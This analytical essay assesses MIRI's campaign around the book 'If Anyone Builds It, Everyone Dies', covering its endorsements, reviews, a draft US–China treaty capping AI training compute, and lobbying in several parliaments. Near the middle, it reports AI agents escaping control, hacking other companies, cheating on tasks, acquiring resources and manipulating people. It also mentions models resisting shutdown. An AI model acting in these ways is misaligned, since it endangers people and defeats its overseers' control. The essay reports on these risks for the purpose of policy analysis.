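Bourgon had expected most well-known people to avoid a book with this title, even if they privately found the danger credible. In June 2025, Bourgon's *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reported that this might be "much less true than I had originally thought". Several scientists and former national security officials had praised advance copies, as had Ben Bernanke, the Nobel-winning economist who once chaired the Federal Reserve.

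According to a staff member, MIRI sent the book to a few obvious sympathisers but mostly chose people whose endorsement would be helpful, often without knowing much about their views on AI. The staff member would have expected Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the computer security expert Bruce Schneier to disagree strongly, if they read the book at all. Few people responded negatively, though some never replied and may have disliked it.

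Personal connections also helped. One supporter gave an advance copy to a childhood friend, the son of an economist who knew most of the well-known people in the profession. The friend liked it enough to recommend it to Bernanke.

A reader objected that the praise for the book was "filtered evidence", since publishers print only the good responses. Ten endorsements would be impressive if MIRI had asked 15 people, but not if it had asked 500. A MIRI staff member said only that MIRI hadn't sent the book to "that many people". Someone else replied that other AI safety groups had tried for years to get similar endorsements and failed. This commenter thought the praise was hardly any evidence that the book was correct, but good evidence that the Overton window had moved.

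Another commenter doubted even that, guessing that the book would have received about the same praise in 2021, and perhaps in 2016, because it was persuasive to a general audience. If so, the main obstacle was the lack of a readable book, and MIRI may have lost more than it realised by cutting back its outreach in 2013.

The endorsers differed in how much of the argument they accepted. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control in the White House, came closest to the title's claim, calling the book a compelling case that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Bernanke praised its account of the risks that AI "could pose". Bengio called it a thought-provoking scenario. Buterin recommended it for understanding why many people worry about superintelligence. Schneier had written in 2023, two days after signing the one-sentence statement on extinction, that he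 did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, endorsed the book despite doubting that AI is on course to cause extinction. In his endorsement, which Soares reproduces in the supplement, he allows that this doubt may be a failure of his own imagination and says the book's proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration. He is a small counterexample to Duleba's view that strict rules depended on officials sharing MIRI's conclusion, though considering a proposal falls well short of adopting it.

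Several commenters thought the blunt title made the endorsements more valuable. Someone who sees it for the first time will probably wonder whether the authors are cranks, and a former Federal Reserve chairman's name on the cover helps to reassure them. The same name on a book with a vague title would attract less attention. In terms of weirdness points, MIRI was making a strange claim and using other people's credibility to partly offset its strangeness.

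The staff member knew of other people with considered opinions on AI who found the book compelling but not wholly convincing, and who did not want to say so publicly. Some of the silence that Duleba had complained about in 2024 therefore remained.

Those who did speak came from opposite ends of American politics. MIRI's list included Whoopi Goldberg, the actor and talk show host, and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist. This mildly eases the concern that a blunt campaign would make extinction a partisan issue, though the two celebrities' remarks don't show how their audiences reacted.

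### The launch

MIRI enlisted its supporters to promote the book. Advance orders count towards first-week sales on bestseller lists, so MIRI offered two online events to people who ordered early. It also ran a competition to design advertisements, wrote discussion questions for reading groups and offered the groups help, possibly including free copies. On the day of publication, it suggested that supporters buy a few copies as Christmas presents.

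According to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, the book reached number 7 on the New York Times list for print and electronic nonfiction and number 8 on the list for hardcovers. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that the book might never have made the list without its supporters.

The ranking therefore partly reflects how well MIRI mobilised people who already agreed with it. It is also a poor guide to the number of readers, because it depends on what else was selling that week. A LessWrong reader asked what the ranking meant when the book had so few Amazon reviews, and another replied that bookshops consider the list when deciding what to stock. If so, purchases by supporters may have helped the book reach other people. MIRI's December report included the ranking and several "best of the year" selections, but no sales figures.

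Many people probably met the argument without buying the book. The New York Times ran a profile of Yudkowsky, and The Atlantic published an edited excerpt from the second chapter. Soares appeared on Bannon's programme, and one or both authors also talked to the liberal columnist Ezra Klein, the writer Sam Harris and the video maker Hank Green. By December, MIRI put the audience for such appearances in the millions. View counts are a loose measure, because one person may watch several times or stop after a minute. But MIRI, a small research institute, had never had an audience of this size for its full argument, and the hosts brought in people who would not have visited its website.

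Yudkowsky and Soares had warned before publication that they would never "see a dime" unless the book did far better than they expected. MIRI was in effect paying for attention, so its loss on the book doesn't count as a failure. A donor would still want to know how much MIRI lost and how many people read the book, to judge whether the same money could have reached more people another way.

### Reviews of the writing

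Reviewers disagreed about how readable the book was, and their opinions did not simply follow their views on AI. The Times of London, in a review that Penguin quotes on its page for the book, found it readable and at points like a thriller. The reviewer thought the authors had made "a credible case for not being mad" but hoped they were mad, because the alternative was so bleak. Transformer agreed that the book should be a wake-up call but called it "such a chore to read".

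Trade reviewers, whose opinions help libraries and bookshops decide what to buy, were mostly favourable. Kirkus Reviews, as quoted on Wikipedia, called the book "timely and terrifying". Publishers Weekly said the warning deserved to be taken seriously, but found some parables weaker than others and noted that the book presented very few opposing views. The New York Times published a hostile review by Stephen Marche.

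Collier already knew the debate when she reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible*. She found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but much less coherent, with examples that didn't quite make sense and premises they never fully explained. She granted that they had not written it for people like her, and said she couldn't guess whether newcomers would find it convincing.

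MIRI's writers had struggled since 2024 to satisfy both experts and beginners, and the authors hoped the online supplement would help. The supplement can't help readers who notice a gap in the book and stop reading, or reviewers who judge only the book.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* dismissed this line of criticism. Its reviewer wrote that when a book claims everyone will die, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct. That is the right standard for a reader deciding what to believe, but MIRI also has to care about the prose, since a true warning will not persuade people who stop reading after 40 pages.

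### Reviews of the argument

The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, called the argument urgent but "not well developed". It also criticised Yudkowsky himself, linking his Harry Potter fan fiction to Caroline Ellison, who ran a trading firm at the centre of Sam Bankman-Fried's financial collapse. Who enjoyed his fiction has no bearing on whether superintelligence would kill people, but it may affect whether people listen. MIRI had reason to want spokespeople without twenty years of such associations.

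Researchers and policy writers concentrated on the evidence. In November 2025, Barnett, who had criticised MIRI's lack of testable predictions the year before, and two colleagues at the AI company Mechanize published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They wrote that no single text united people worried about AI, but that this book came closest to being the standard case. They complained that it contained much less evidence than its title had led them to expect. They have an interest in the matter, since they acknowledge that critics accuse their own work of endangering the world. But their complaint fits the structure of the book, which relies heavily on analogies and an invented story. The book's case would be easier to defend if it claimed only that a disaster was likely enough to justify a halt.

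Kraus took a more moderate position in Lawfare that December. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) criticizes the authors' certainty in its title, but the criticism also applies to anyone certain of the opposite. If the questions are still open, a government that lets companies go ahead is gambling on the answers. Kraus began with Yudkowsky's April Fool's Day 2022 post, which announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The joke was bleak enough that people debated how seriously to take it, and three years later Kraus used it to introduce the authors as people who had given up.

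Some critics reject the idea of AI that becomes generally smarter than people. The AAUP-NC Critical AI Policy Project's *We Can Totally Just Unplug It, and Also We Should* (2026) called the book "immensely frustrating" and answered a video by Soares instead. It argues that "general intelligence" comes from the study of IQ tests, where psychologists proposed a single underlying ability to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. The writer considers that ability a fiction.

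Even if this is right about human test scores, the book's argument doesn't depend on such an ability existing. MIRI defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine with a separate skill for each kind of thinking would be just as dangerous. The objection is stronger against the idea that an AI could improve all its abilities at once by improving a single underlying one.

### Changes after publication

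In December 2025, MIRI wrote that mainstream coverage of the industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, that strangers and friends were more aware of the issue, and that conversations with policymakers were more productive than a year before. It added that people seemed more receptive when they heard about the danger from sources they already trusted, so for 2026 it planned to produce less new material and help other people use what it had.

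MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's overall impact. The praise it had reported from members of Congress is weak evidence, because private compliments may only be polite and don't commit anyone to a position. Representative Brad Sherman gave slightly stronger evidence of support in January 2026, when he held up the book in Congress. In *Today might be my last birthday*, a campaigner listed the book's endorsements among several things that had made governments easier to approach, along with the 2023 statement on extinction and Hinton's departure from Google.

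Others had a very different impression of the public mood. In 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced Soares as someone who had kept warning about extinction after most people had lost interest. The episode said, "Collectively, we just stopped talking about the end of the world." Like MIRI's account, this is an impression, not a measurement. But the episode's title would be hard to understand if the book had transformed public discussion within a few months.

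The discussion changed later in 2026, after events that the book had not caused. That autumn, MIRI announced that the global conversation on AI had begun, and cited a resignation at Anthropic, calls from inside the industry for a slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI agents.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) had reviewed some of these incidents on the book's first anniversary, when Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien celebrated "still being alive and fighting" by giving away 1,000 electronic copies. By their account, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, quickly got onto the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. They also describe a similar incident involving Anthropic's systems, in which agents manipulated people.

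Parts of this resemble the story of Sable, especially the escape into other companies' systems. The incidents make it harder to dismiss that part of the book as fiction. They also answer some of Barnett's complaint, because the book described a kind of misbehaviour that people could observe before any final disaster. They don't show that everyone would die. Linß noted in September that, by the companies' own accounts, they were still getting such incidents under control. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect that while the systems are relatively weak. Someone more optimistic could say that developers were now getting the practice they needed, but the earlier dispute about whether those lessons will hold for a stronger system would remain.

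The incidents also make the book's effect nearly impossible to isolate. Someone who became worried in September 2026 might have read it a year earlier, or might only have seen the news. National polls do not separate the two, and YouGov's finding that concern had grown among liberals since 2023 covers too long a period to show the book's effect. The book may have mattered mainly because it was already available when the news broke. Duleba had wanted durable material ready for people who became interested through the news, and Linß was reviewing the German edition just as the press was carrying many warnings about AI.

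The book was a good test of one part of MIRI's theory of change, that a candid message could reach the public and people close to power. It reached them with a great deal of organised help, but the evidence that it changed beliefs is weaker. The endorsements show that serious people would recommend the argument, often without accepting its conclusion, and the surveys at Soares's Harvard talk recorded modest changes in an audience that had chosen to come. MIRI could have learned more from the anniversary giveaway by choosing recipients at random from the people who wanted a copy, then later comparing them with those who didn't get one.

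Praise for the book doesn't show whether belief in its argument will lead legislators to pass drastic laws. An agreement between governments was even harder to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in English and promoted the book mainly through American and British media, but a halt would also need the support of officials in Beijing.

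## The draft treaty and MIRI's meetings with lawmakers

In November 2025, two months after the book came out, MIRI's governance researchers published a detailed plan for a halt led jointly by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) expanded the treaty on the book's website into fifteen articles, with notes on arms control precedents. The researchers wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist, but they wanted leaders to have a text ready if that changed. They thought the halt might have to last for decades.

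### Limits on training and chips

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the draft limits how many anyone may use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | The developer hands over its code and data beforehand, uses only approved methods, and gets written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
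| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Forbidden |

The ban covers training runs smaller than some that developers had already completed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models, partly because developers had published many of them and nobody could recall them. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They chose a low limit to leave room for mistakes and for better algorithms.

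The draft would also require anyone whose chips in one place have more computing power than 16 H100s to keep them in a facility that inspectors monitor. The H100 is an Nvidia chip made for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

On the draft's assumptions, each chip in a data centre of 10,000 H100s does about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, so the centre does about 10<sup>19</sup>. It would pass the first threshold in about 17 minutes and reach the forbidden level in about 28 hours. Monitoring would therefore begin on the first day. The company that owned the centre would keep its chips, could probably leave them where they were, and could go on selling access to existing chatbots. Its government would register the chips, update the register every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved them. Inspectors might install cameras, measure the building's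 power use and rerun some of the work the company had declared. They might also slow the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

A cluster of 16 H100s would need a week to reach the first threshold and two years to reach the second, which is why the draft exempts smaller clusters. The draft is inconsistent about how long governments have to find the rest. The treaty text gives them 120 days, but an appendix on how to do the work allows up to two years for the smallest clusters.

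### Research, inspections and force

To keep better algorithms from undermining the cap, the draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Countries would have to ban funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues called restricting research "normally a bad idea" but considered it necessary. They estimated that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work.

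American law has a precedent. A 1946 act treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen comes up with it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional.

The United States and China would each use their own intelligence services to check on everyone else, and a shared technical body would pass all its information to both. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum. The two governments could order an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to open it within 24 hours. But both would have to consent to the order, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, which is a serious gap in an agreement designed for governments that do not trust each other.

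Enforcement would begin with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a data centre by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb it, whether or not the owner's country had signed. Yudkowsky had demanded much the same in TIME, but the draft adds conditions he had not spelled out there. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, could not annex territory, and would face a review afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind countries that hadn't signed, some of which might have nuclear weapons.

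The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a monitored international project was ready to proceed. The treaty itself includes neither these conditions nor a procedure for deciding when they have been met. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, which neither the United States nor China seems likely to do.

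### Why the team accepts only a halt

The same team's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* had compared four possible futures in May 2025 and rated each for four dangers. One of these is "lock-in", in which harmful conditions become permanent, for instance under a worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
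| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In a national project, the American government would race to build superintelligence and use it to control AI development everywhere else. This might keep the technology away from terrorists, but it would give rivals a reason to attack before the project succeeded. The team also thought the government would be racing to build something it could not control. MIRI's *Summary* adds that winning the race would not help, because the AI systems would end up with the power.

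Light-touch regulation is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies make most decisions. The team expected this arrangement to end badly or not to last, since governments would step in once AI mattered enough to their armed forces. The team also expected companies to release models that could help people make biological weapons, which are easier to build than to defend against.

The threat of sabotage resembles nuclear deterrence. Each country holds back because its rivals would hack or destroy any project that went too far. That could slow all of them down even if they didn't trust each other much, but only while they could see each other's progress and act in time. A misjudgement could start a war.

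The team therefore judged that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk. The comparison somewhat favors the halt, because its low risk ratings assume that governments have managed to set one up and maintain it. The team lists the difficulty of doing so as a separate drawback. An official might reasonably choose a mediocre arrangement over a better one that is unlikely to happen. The ratings for loss of control also depend on MIRI's view of alignment, and someone who expected companies to solve alignment would rate light-touch regulation much more favorably.

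### Objections to the draft

A government could hide chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 H100s or more, which need heavy power lines and give off a lot of heat. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet 1,000 chips could reach the forbidden level in under twelve days. The resulting model would be no more advanced than existing ones, so a single hidden site of this size would not be an immediate disaster. Many such sites would be more worrying, and they estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Military data centres might also get fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring. That would make the agreement easier to sign, but a secret project would probably be in one of these data centres.

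Progress in algorithms is an even harder problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If secret research kept up that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three, so inspectors would be looking for single chips. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. The ban is one of the draft's weakest answers because, although the reasoning for it is sound, nobody knows whether it would work.

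Existing models could cause a similar problem if they became good enough to do the research themselves. In August 2025 the team thought the models did not clearly have that ability. It warned that if they gained it, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. The promise that people can keep their chatbots therefore depends on how soon a halt begins.

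Governments could also use the tools for monitoring chips and researchers against their critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, would have unrivalled power. This argument matters only if the first superintelligence might obey its makers, which MIRI thinks very unlikely, so it is stronger for people who are more optimistic about alignment than MIRI is. It also does not address the power the draft gives Washington and Beijing. Other countries could suggest amendments, but unless the two governments chose to admit others to the council that runs the treaty, they could change it for everyone by agreeing between themselves.

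Readers of MIRI's 2024 strategy had feared a sudden surge in AI abilities when a pause ended, because developers would have many more chips by then. The draft does not address this directly, but it would help by stopping research into better AI chips and letting the two governments cap yearly production. If the halt ended as planned, a single monitored project would take over and there would be no race. A sudden collapse of the halt would be more dangerous, because the draft leaves existing chips in use. Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy those chips, after which a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided that the benefits of present-day AI were worth the extra risk.

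The last objection is that neither the United States nor China has much reason to sign. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone. That is a good reason for each country to insist that the other join, but not for either to want a halt. They answer that leaders would act if they understood that the risk of extinction was even 10%. Duleba's strategy relied on the same unproven assumption that belief would lead to drastic action.

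Their proposal for reaching the agreement in stages is more persuasive. The two governments could begin with a joint declaration and shared information about AI developments, then notify each other before large training runs, and accept limits only later. An official could support the early stages without thinking that everyone was about to die, but governments might stop at those stages and never accept the limits.

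### Washington and Ottawa

An official who listens to MIRI gives it attention, but endorses a position only by backing it publicly. A bill puts a proposal before a legislature in legal language, and a binding commitment is a law or treaty that somebody has to obey.

Most of MIRI's work with governments has been in Washington. US tax law limits MIRI's lobbying, but explaining the danger or how inspectors might monitor chips does not count towards the limit. In its December 2025 appeal, MIRI said it wanted to turn its research into "shovel-ready packages" for politicians, including the exact legislative steps needed to monitor chips. If one of these packages became a bill, promoting it could count towards the limit.

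On 26 November 2025 Bourgon, who grew up in Ontario, testified to the Canadian House of Commons committee on access to information, privacy and ethics. The Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025) records his blunt warning that if the race towards superintelligence continued with anything like present techniques, people would lose control of AI by default, and that this would probably lead to human extinction. He made much milder requests, asking Canada to call the race too dangerous, help start a global conversation, and perhaps question the heads of AI companies under oath. When a member asked whether a moratorium was needed, he answered that one country slowing down would not stop the others and that the best chance was an international agreement.

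Thériault, the member who had proposed the study, had already read MIRI's material on the off-switch. Duleba had hoped that durable writing would reach legislators in this way. Thériault asked Bourgon to explain the off-switch, and Bourgon replied that "branding is hard", that an off-switch would not shut down all AI, and that the political will to use one did not yet exist.

Others in the room were less convinced. One member classed Bourgon with the "doomers" and recalled scientists who had once said that travelling by car at 100 kilometres an hour would kill people. The other witness, a lawyer named Antoine Guilmain, could not define superintelligence and questioned whether a moratorium on something undefined was the right course. The draft agreement, which MIRI had published that month, defines superintelligence as AI capable of destroying humanity. It largely avoids the difficulty of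 definition, though, because inspectors would count chips and operations and check that developers used only approved methods, and would not have to recognise a superintelligence.

### Sanders, Sherman and the China memo

Early in 2026 Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont. Sanders released a nine-minute video of the meeting, and MIRI reported that a two-minute clip from it spread widely on Twitter. The video brought a private briefing to an audience MIRI could not easily have reached by itself.

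At the end of April Sanders held an online forum on the need for international cooperation against the "existential threat" of AI. His panel included two Chinese scientists, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan. In the remarks MIRI quoted, he compared the situation to nuclear arms control and said countries should come together on AI as well. He also said there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. That statement is a reason for caution about MIRI's more hopeful reports of its meetings, since it came from a sympathetic senator more than two years after Bourgon addressed Schumer's forum.

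Representative Brad Sherman went a little further towards legislation. A month after he held up the book at a congressional hearing, he announced that he was pushing a bill to address how little the country spends on keeping AI controllable, and mentioned the book again. MIRI welcomed this as a sign that policymakers were starting to recognise the danger, but said that international coordination was still necessary. Sherman's announcement shows that the book could help a legislator make a case for action, though he argued for research and control rather than a halt.

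MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo published in April and updated in October, collects Chinese statements that suggest China would stop, although American officials often object that it would not. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", which is close to MIRI's idea of an off-switch. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for AI that always remains under human control. In September 2026 China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity wrote about AI improving itself and reports of models resisting shutdown.

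These statements suggest that Chinese leaders have considered the danger, but they are weaker evidence that China would accept the draft. MIRI chose them because they were promising, and even so, none of the officials it quotes proposes to stop frontier development. Most of the officials call for cooperation, often through the United Nations, whereas the draft would give control to two governments. The most alarming remarks come from scientists such as Yi Zeng, who has warned of extinction and signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. The closest thing to a commitment in the memo is a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, which did not require either country to open data centres to inspectors.

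### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies legislators, has tried plain speech with far more of them than MIRI has reported meeting. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings she gave to British parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. In 126 of them she spoke to parliamentarians themselves, mostly members of the Commons or Lords. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti puts the organisation's total at more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year.

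ControlAI asked British lawmakers to support a short statement. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". Signatories ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. By July the number had passed 125, according to Fortune (2026), and Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading the campaign.

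When García Martínez first showed the statement to staff and MPs, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Legislators did sign it, which is some of the best evidence so far that they can hear MIRI's warning and remain willing to talk. But signing was easier than endorsing MIRI's whole position, because the statement attributes the warning to famous people and asks for regulation, a much smaller demand than a halt. ControlAI raised the case for a prohibition more directly as legislators came to know the subject.

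The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After about 40 or 50, supporters began introducing García Martínez to colleagues, and more voters were writing to their MPs with ControlAI's email tool. She attributes the growth partly to the briefings and partly to outside events, including faked sexual images and the speed of AI progress.

She found that a legislator's party mattered less than whether they had studied computing or worked on a problem that requires many countries to cooperate, such as the environment. She advises campaigners to tell every party the same thing. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what they could do, and since then she has suggested practical steps earlier in the conversation. She also advises giving way on details while protecting the parts a policy cannot work without. MIRI is warier of compromise, but it made a similar choice in its draft treaty,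 which lets people keep their chips.

In December 2025 some MPs openly called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the next month the House of Lords debated an international moratorium. The campaign has also led to proposed legislation. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment, sponsored by 11 MPs from three parties, that would create legal powers to deal with catastrophic AI risk. The House had not yet considered it at the time. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

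Miotti also says ControlAI's work led to the Canadian hearings, whereas Thériault told the committee that a public statement on superintelligence had prompted him to propose the study. Both accounts could be true, but they show how hard it is to credit any one organisation with a politician's decision.

### From attention to binding commitments

| Event | Furthest stage | What the officials supported |
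|---|---|---|
| Bourgon's testimony in Canada | Attention | No position on a halt |
| Sanders's meeting with Yudkowsky and Soares | Attention | Publicising the warning |
| Sanders's forum | Endorsement | International cooperation against an existential threat |
| Sherman's announcement | Endorsement, with a bill promised | Work on keeping AI controllable |
| Chinese officials' statements | Endorsement | Global governance and human control of AI |
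| ControlAI's statement | Endorsement | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| The amendment sponsored by 11 MPs | Proposed legislation | Legal powers over catastrophic AI risk |
| Sobel's bill | Bill | A ban on developing superintelligence |

None of these events produced a binding commitment to stop frontier development. Sobel's bill is the closest to what MIRI wants, but a proposal at a later stage does not always have more support. A single MP can introduce a private member's bill, while ControlAI had to persuade more than 125 people to sign its statement. A British minister deciding whether to raise a halt with Washington would probably learn more about Parliament's views from the signatures than from the bill.

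## New campaigns and public alarm in 2026

No government was close to signing MIRI's draft treaty in 2026. MIRI's communications staff, now thirteen people, returned to the first step of the 2024 plan and tried to get the warning to a much larger audience. The public became far more alarmed about AI in the second half of the year, but it is hard to tell how much MIRI contributed to that.

### A daily newsroom and somebody else's film

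MIRI's writers launched AI StopWatch in May, after a month of private testing. They post two to five short pieces every day and collect them each evening in an email and a podcast of ten to twenty minutes. By late 2026 they had put out 196 issues, according to *AI StopWatch*, the newsletter's entry in the Reletter directory. In 2024 Duleba had wanted to begin with books and websites and leave the news until later, and the new website, the book and the treaty did all come first.

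Howe, a former teacher, explained his reason for the project in *Against the AI Framing Multiverse*. The students most likely to speak up in his classroom were the ones who had done the reading. He thought adults could not do the reading on AI because news articles rest on incompatible assumptions. On the same day, one writer assumes that AI will take every job and another that it is a scam. Howe wanted a site with a single consistent picture that he could recommend to his mother, his representative in Congress and journalists without contacts in the industry.

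The writers state their assumption openly in their tagline, "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction", but try not to press the point in every post. They also cover jobs, privacy and "slop", the low-quality material that AI produces in bulk. Howe is happy to supply "ammunition" to people who want to stop the AI race for their own reasons, as long as his colleagues can still criticise bad arguments. This is a clear change from 2024, when readers suggested appealing to such worries and Duleba argued that only the full danger would justify a halt. The risk is that people who subscribe for news about jobs will keep reading only those posts.

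MIRI also promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary by outside filmmakers who interviewed two of its staff. In March, it asked supporters to help the film succeed in cinemas. In June, when the film was streaming in the United States, MIRI asked them to post reviews, record short videos recommending it and tell their families. The film sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, which the filmmakers told MIRI was better than an average documentary does in its entire run. MIRI still thought the film had not reached "a critical mass".

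Promoting the film fitted MIRI's conclusion after the book that people listen more readily to sources they already trust. It also cost much less than making a film would have. But MIRI gave up control of the wording, which its writers had spent most of 2024 fighting over. They partly made up for this by writing answers to questions newcomers might have after seeing the film, including points they wished it had covered in more detail.

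The plan changed most on protests. In 2024 MIRI had decided to leave these to other groups. By the summer of 2026 it was telling newsletter readers the time and place of a march in San Francisco and asking visitors to its website to pledge to march in Washington. The Washington march will go ahead only if 100,000 other people make the same pledge. This condition addresses a common problem for organisers, that people don't want to travel across the country to join a small crowd. But the pledge requires almost nothing of a supporter until the target is met, so the number of pledges is a poor guide to how many people would come.

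### The donotaccept.ai campaign

In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic. It centres on a film. MIRI planned to show the film in cinemas and to run outdoor advertising in New York. Bourgon said that companies were racing to build superintelligence and that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it".

The campaign imitates the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading. Its website, *Do not accept*, lists five terms that AI companies have supposedly imposed on everyone:

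1. Their AIs are already escaping control.
2. Nobody understands how the systems work.
3. The companies keep breaking their safety commitments.
4. All this "will very likely kill everyone".
5. Nobody can stop, because someone else might build it first.

News reports and company documents appear beneath the terms as evidence. Visitors can refuse the terms by adding their names, and can also give a job title or a reason.

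MIRI had been debating the use of emotion since at least 2024, when Howe wrote that it was still deciding whether to use "authentic human connections" in its work, because many intellectuals assume that nobody can be impartial about something they have feelings about. He thought the science should be dispassionate, but suspected that people would not respond to its findings without some human feeling. The film appeals mainly to feeling, and the website gives the reasons.

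In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) thought this would fail with anyone new to the subject. The film tells viewers that superintelligence threatens everything they love but gives no reason to believe it. Most people already agree that human extinction would be bad, so making them feel sad about it changes nothing. They don't see how extinction is connected to a technology they know mainly from bad customer-service chatbots. The user compared the film to an advertisement claiming that scientists are trying to kill you and inviting you to read more online.

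The user also complained that neither the film nor the website defined superintelligence. That would have been a small fault in 2024, but by November 2026 the word had a second meaning. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). A viewer who had heard only the president's usage could think MIRI opposed all AI.

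Caleb Biddulph replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous machines from films such as *The Terminator*. He wrote that AI safety groups offered many intellectual introductions, and that some people respond better when the feeling comes before the argument. Another reader, Seth Herd, thought almost any advertising was better than none, because people expect an important cause to advertise and may read silence as a lack of concern.

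The critic accepted that emotion was a good way to get attention, and asked only that it come with a reason. This seems right, and a sentence or two about agents that had broken out of their tests might have been enough. Biddulph's reply also depends on the *Terminator* association that Duleba had tried to avoid. But an advertisement doesn't have to persuade anyone by itself. In Duleba's plan, short-lived material was supposed to send people to durable material, and the website does contain evidence. The advertisement is therefore best judged by how many viewers visit the site and how far they read, compared with viewers of a version that includes one reason.

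### Whether the demand or the tone had changed

That autumn MIRI also addressed policymakers directly. Aaron Scher, first author of the draft treaty, wrote a statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. He begins by observing that MIRI has warned of extinction for more than two decades and that people in policy have only recently learned of the danger. MIRI likewise opens its autumn newsletter, headed "Meeting the moment", by announcing that the global conversation has begun. Duleba had been planning in 2024 how to start that conversation, but her successors were writing for people who had already heard the warning and wanted to know what to do about it.

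The wording of MIRI's public material had shifted slightly too.

| | 2024 strategy | 2026 material |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Misaligned superintelligence "will kill everyone" | Extinction is the "default consequence" (home page); the race is "likely to end in human extinction" (page for volunteers); this "will very likely kill everyone" (advertising campaign) |
| Demand | Major powers "shut down" frontier development worldwide | "An urgent, international pause" (page for volunteers); a "global halt" (June newsletter); delay "for as long as necessary" (home page) |

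The newer descriptions of the danger are no less alarming, but they leave room for doubt, as the book's sympathetic reviewer had wanted when he asked for the word "probably". The change is limited, because the book's title still has no qualification and MIRI was still giving copies away in September.

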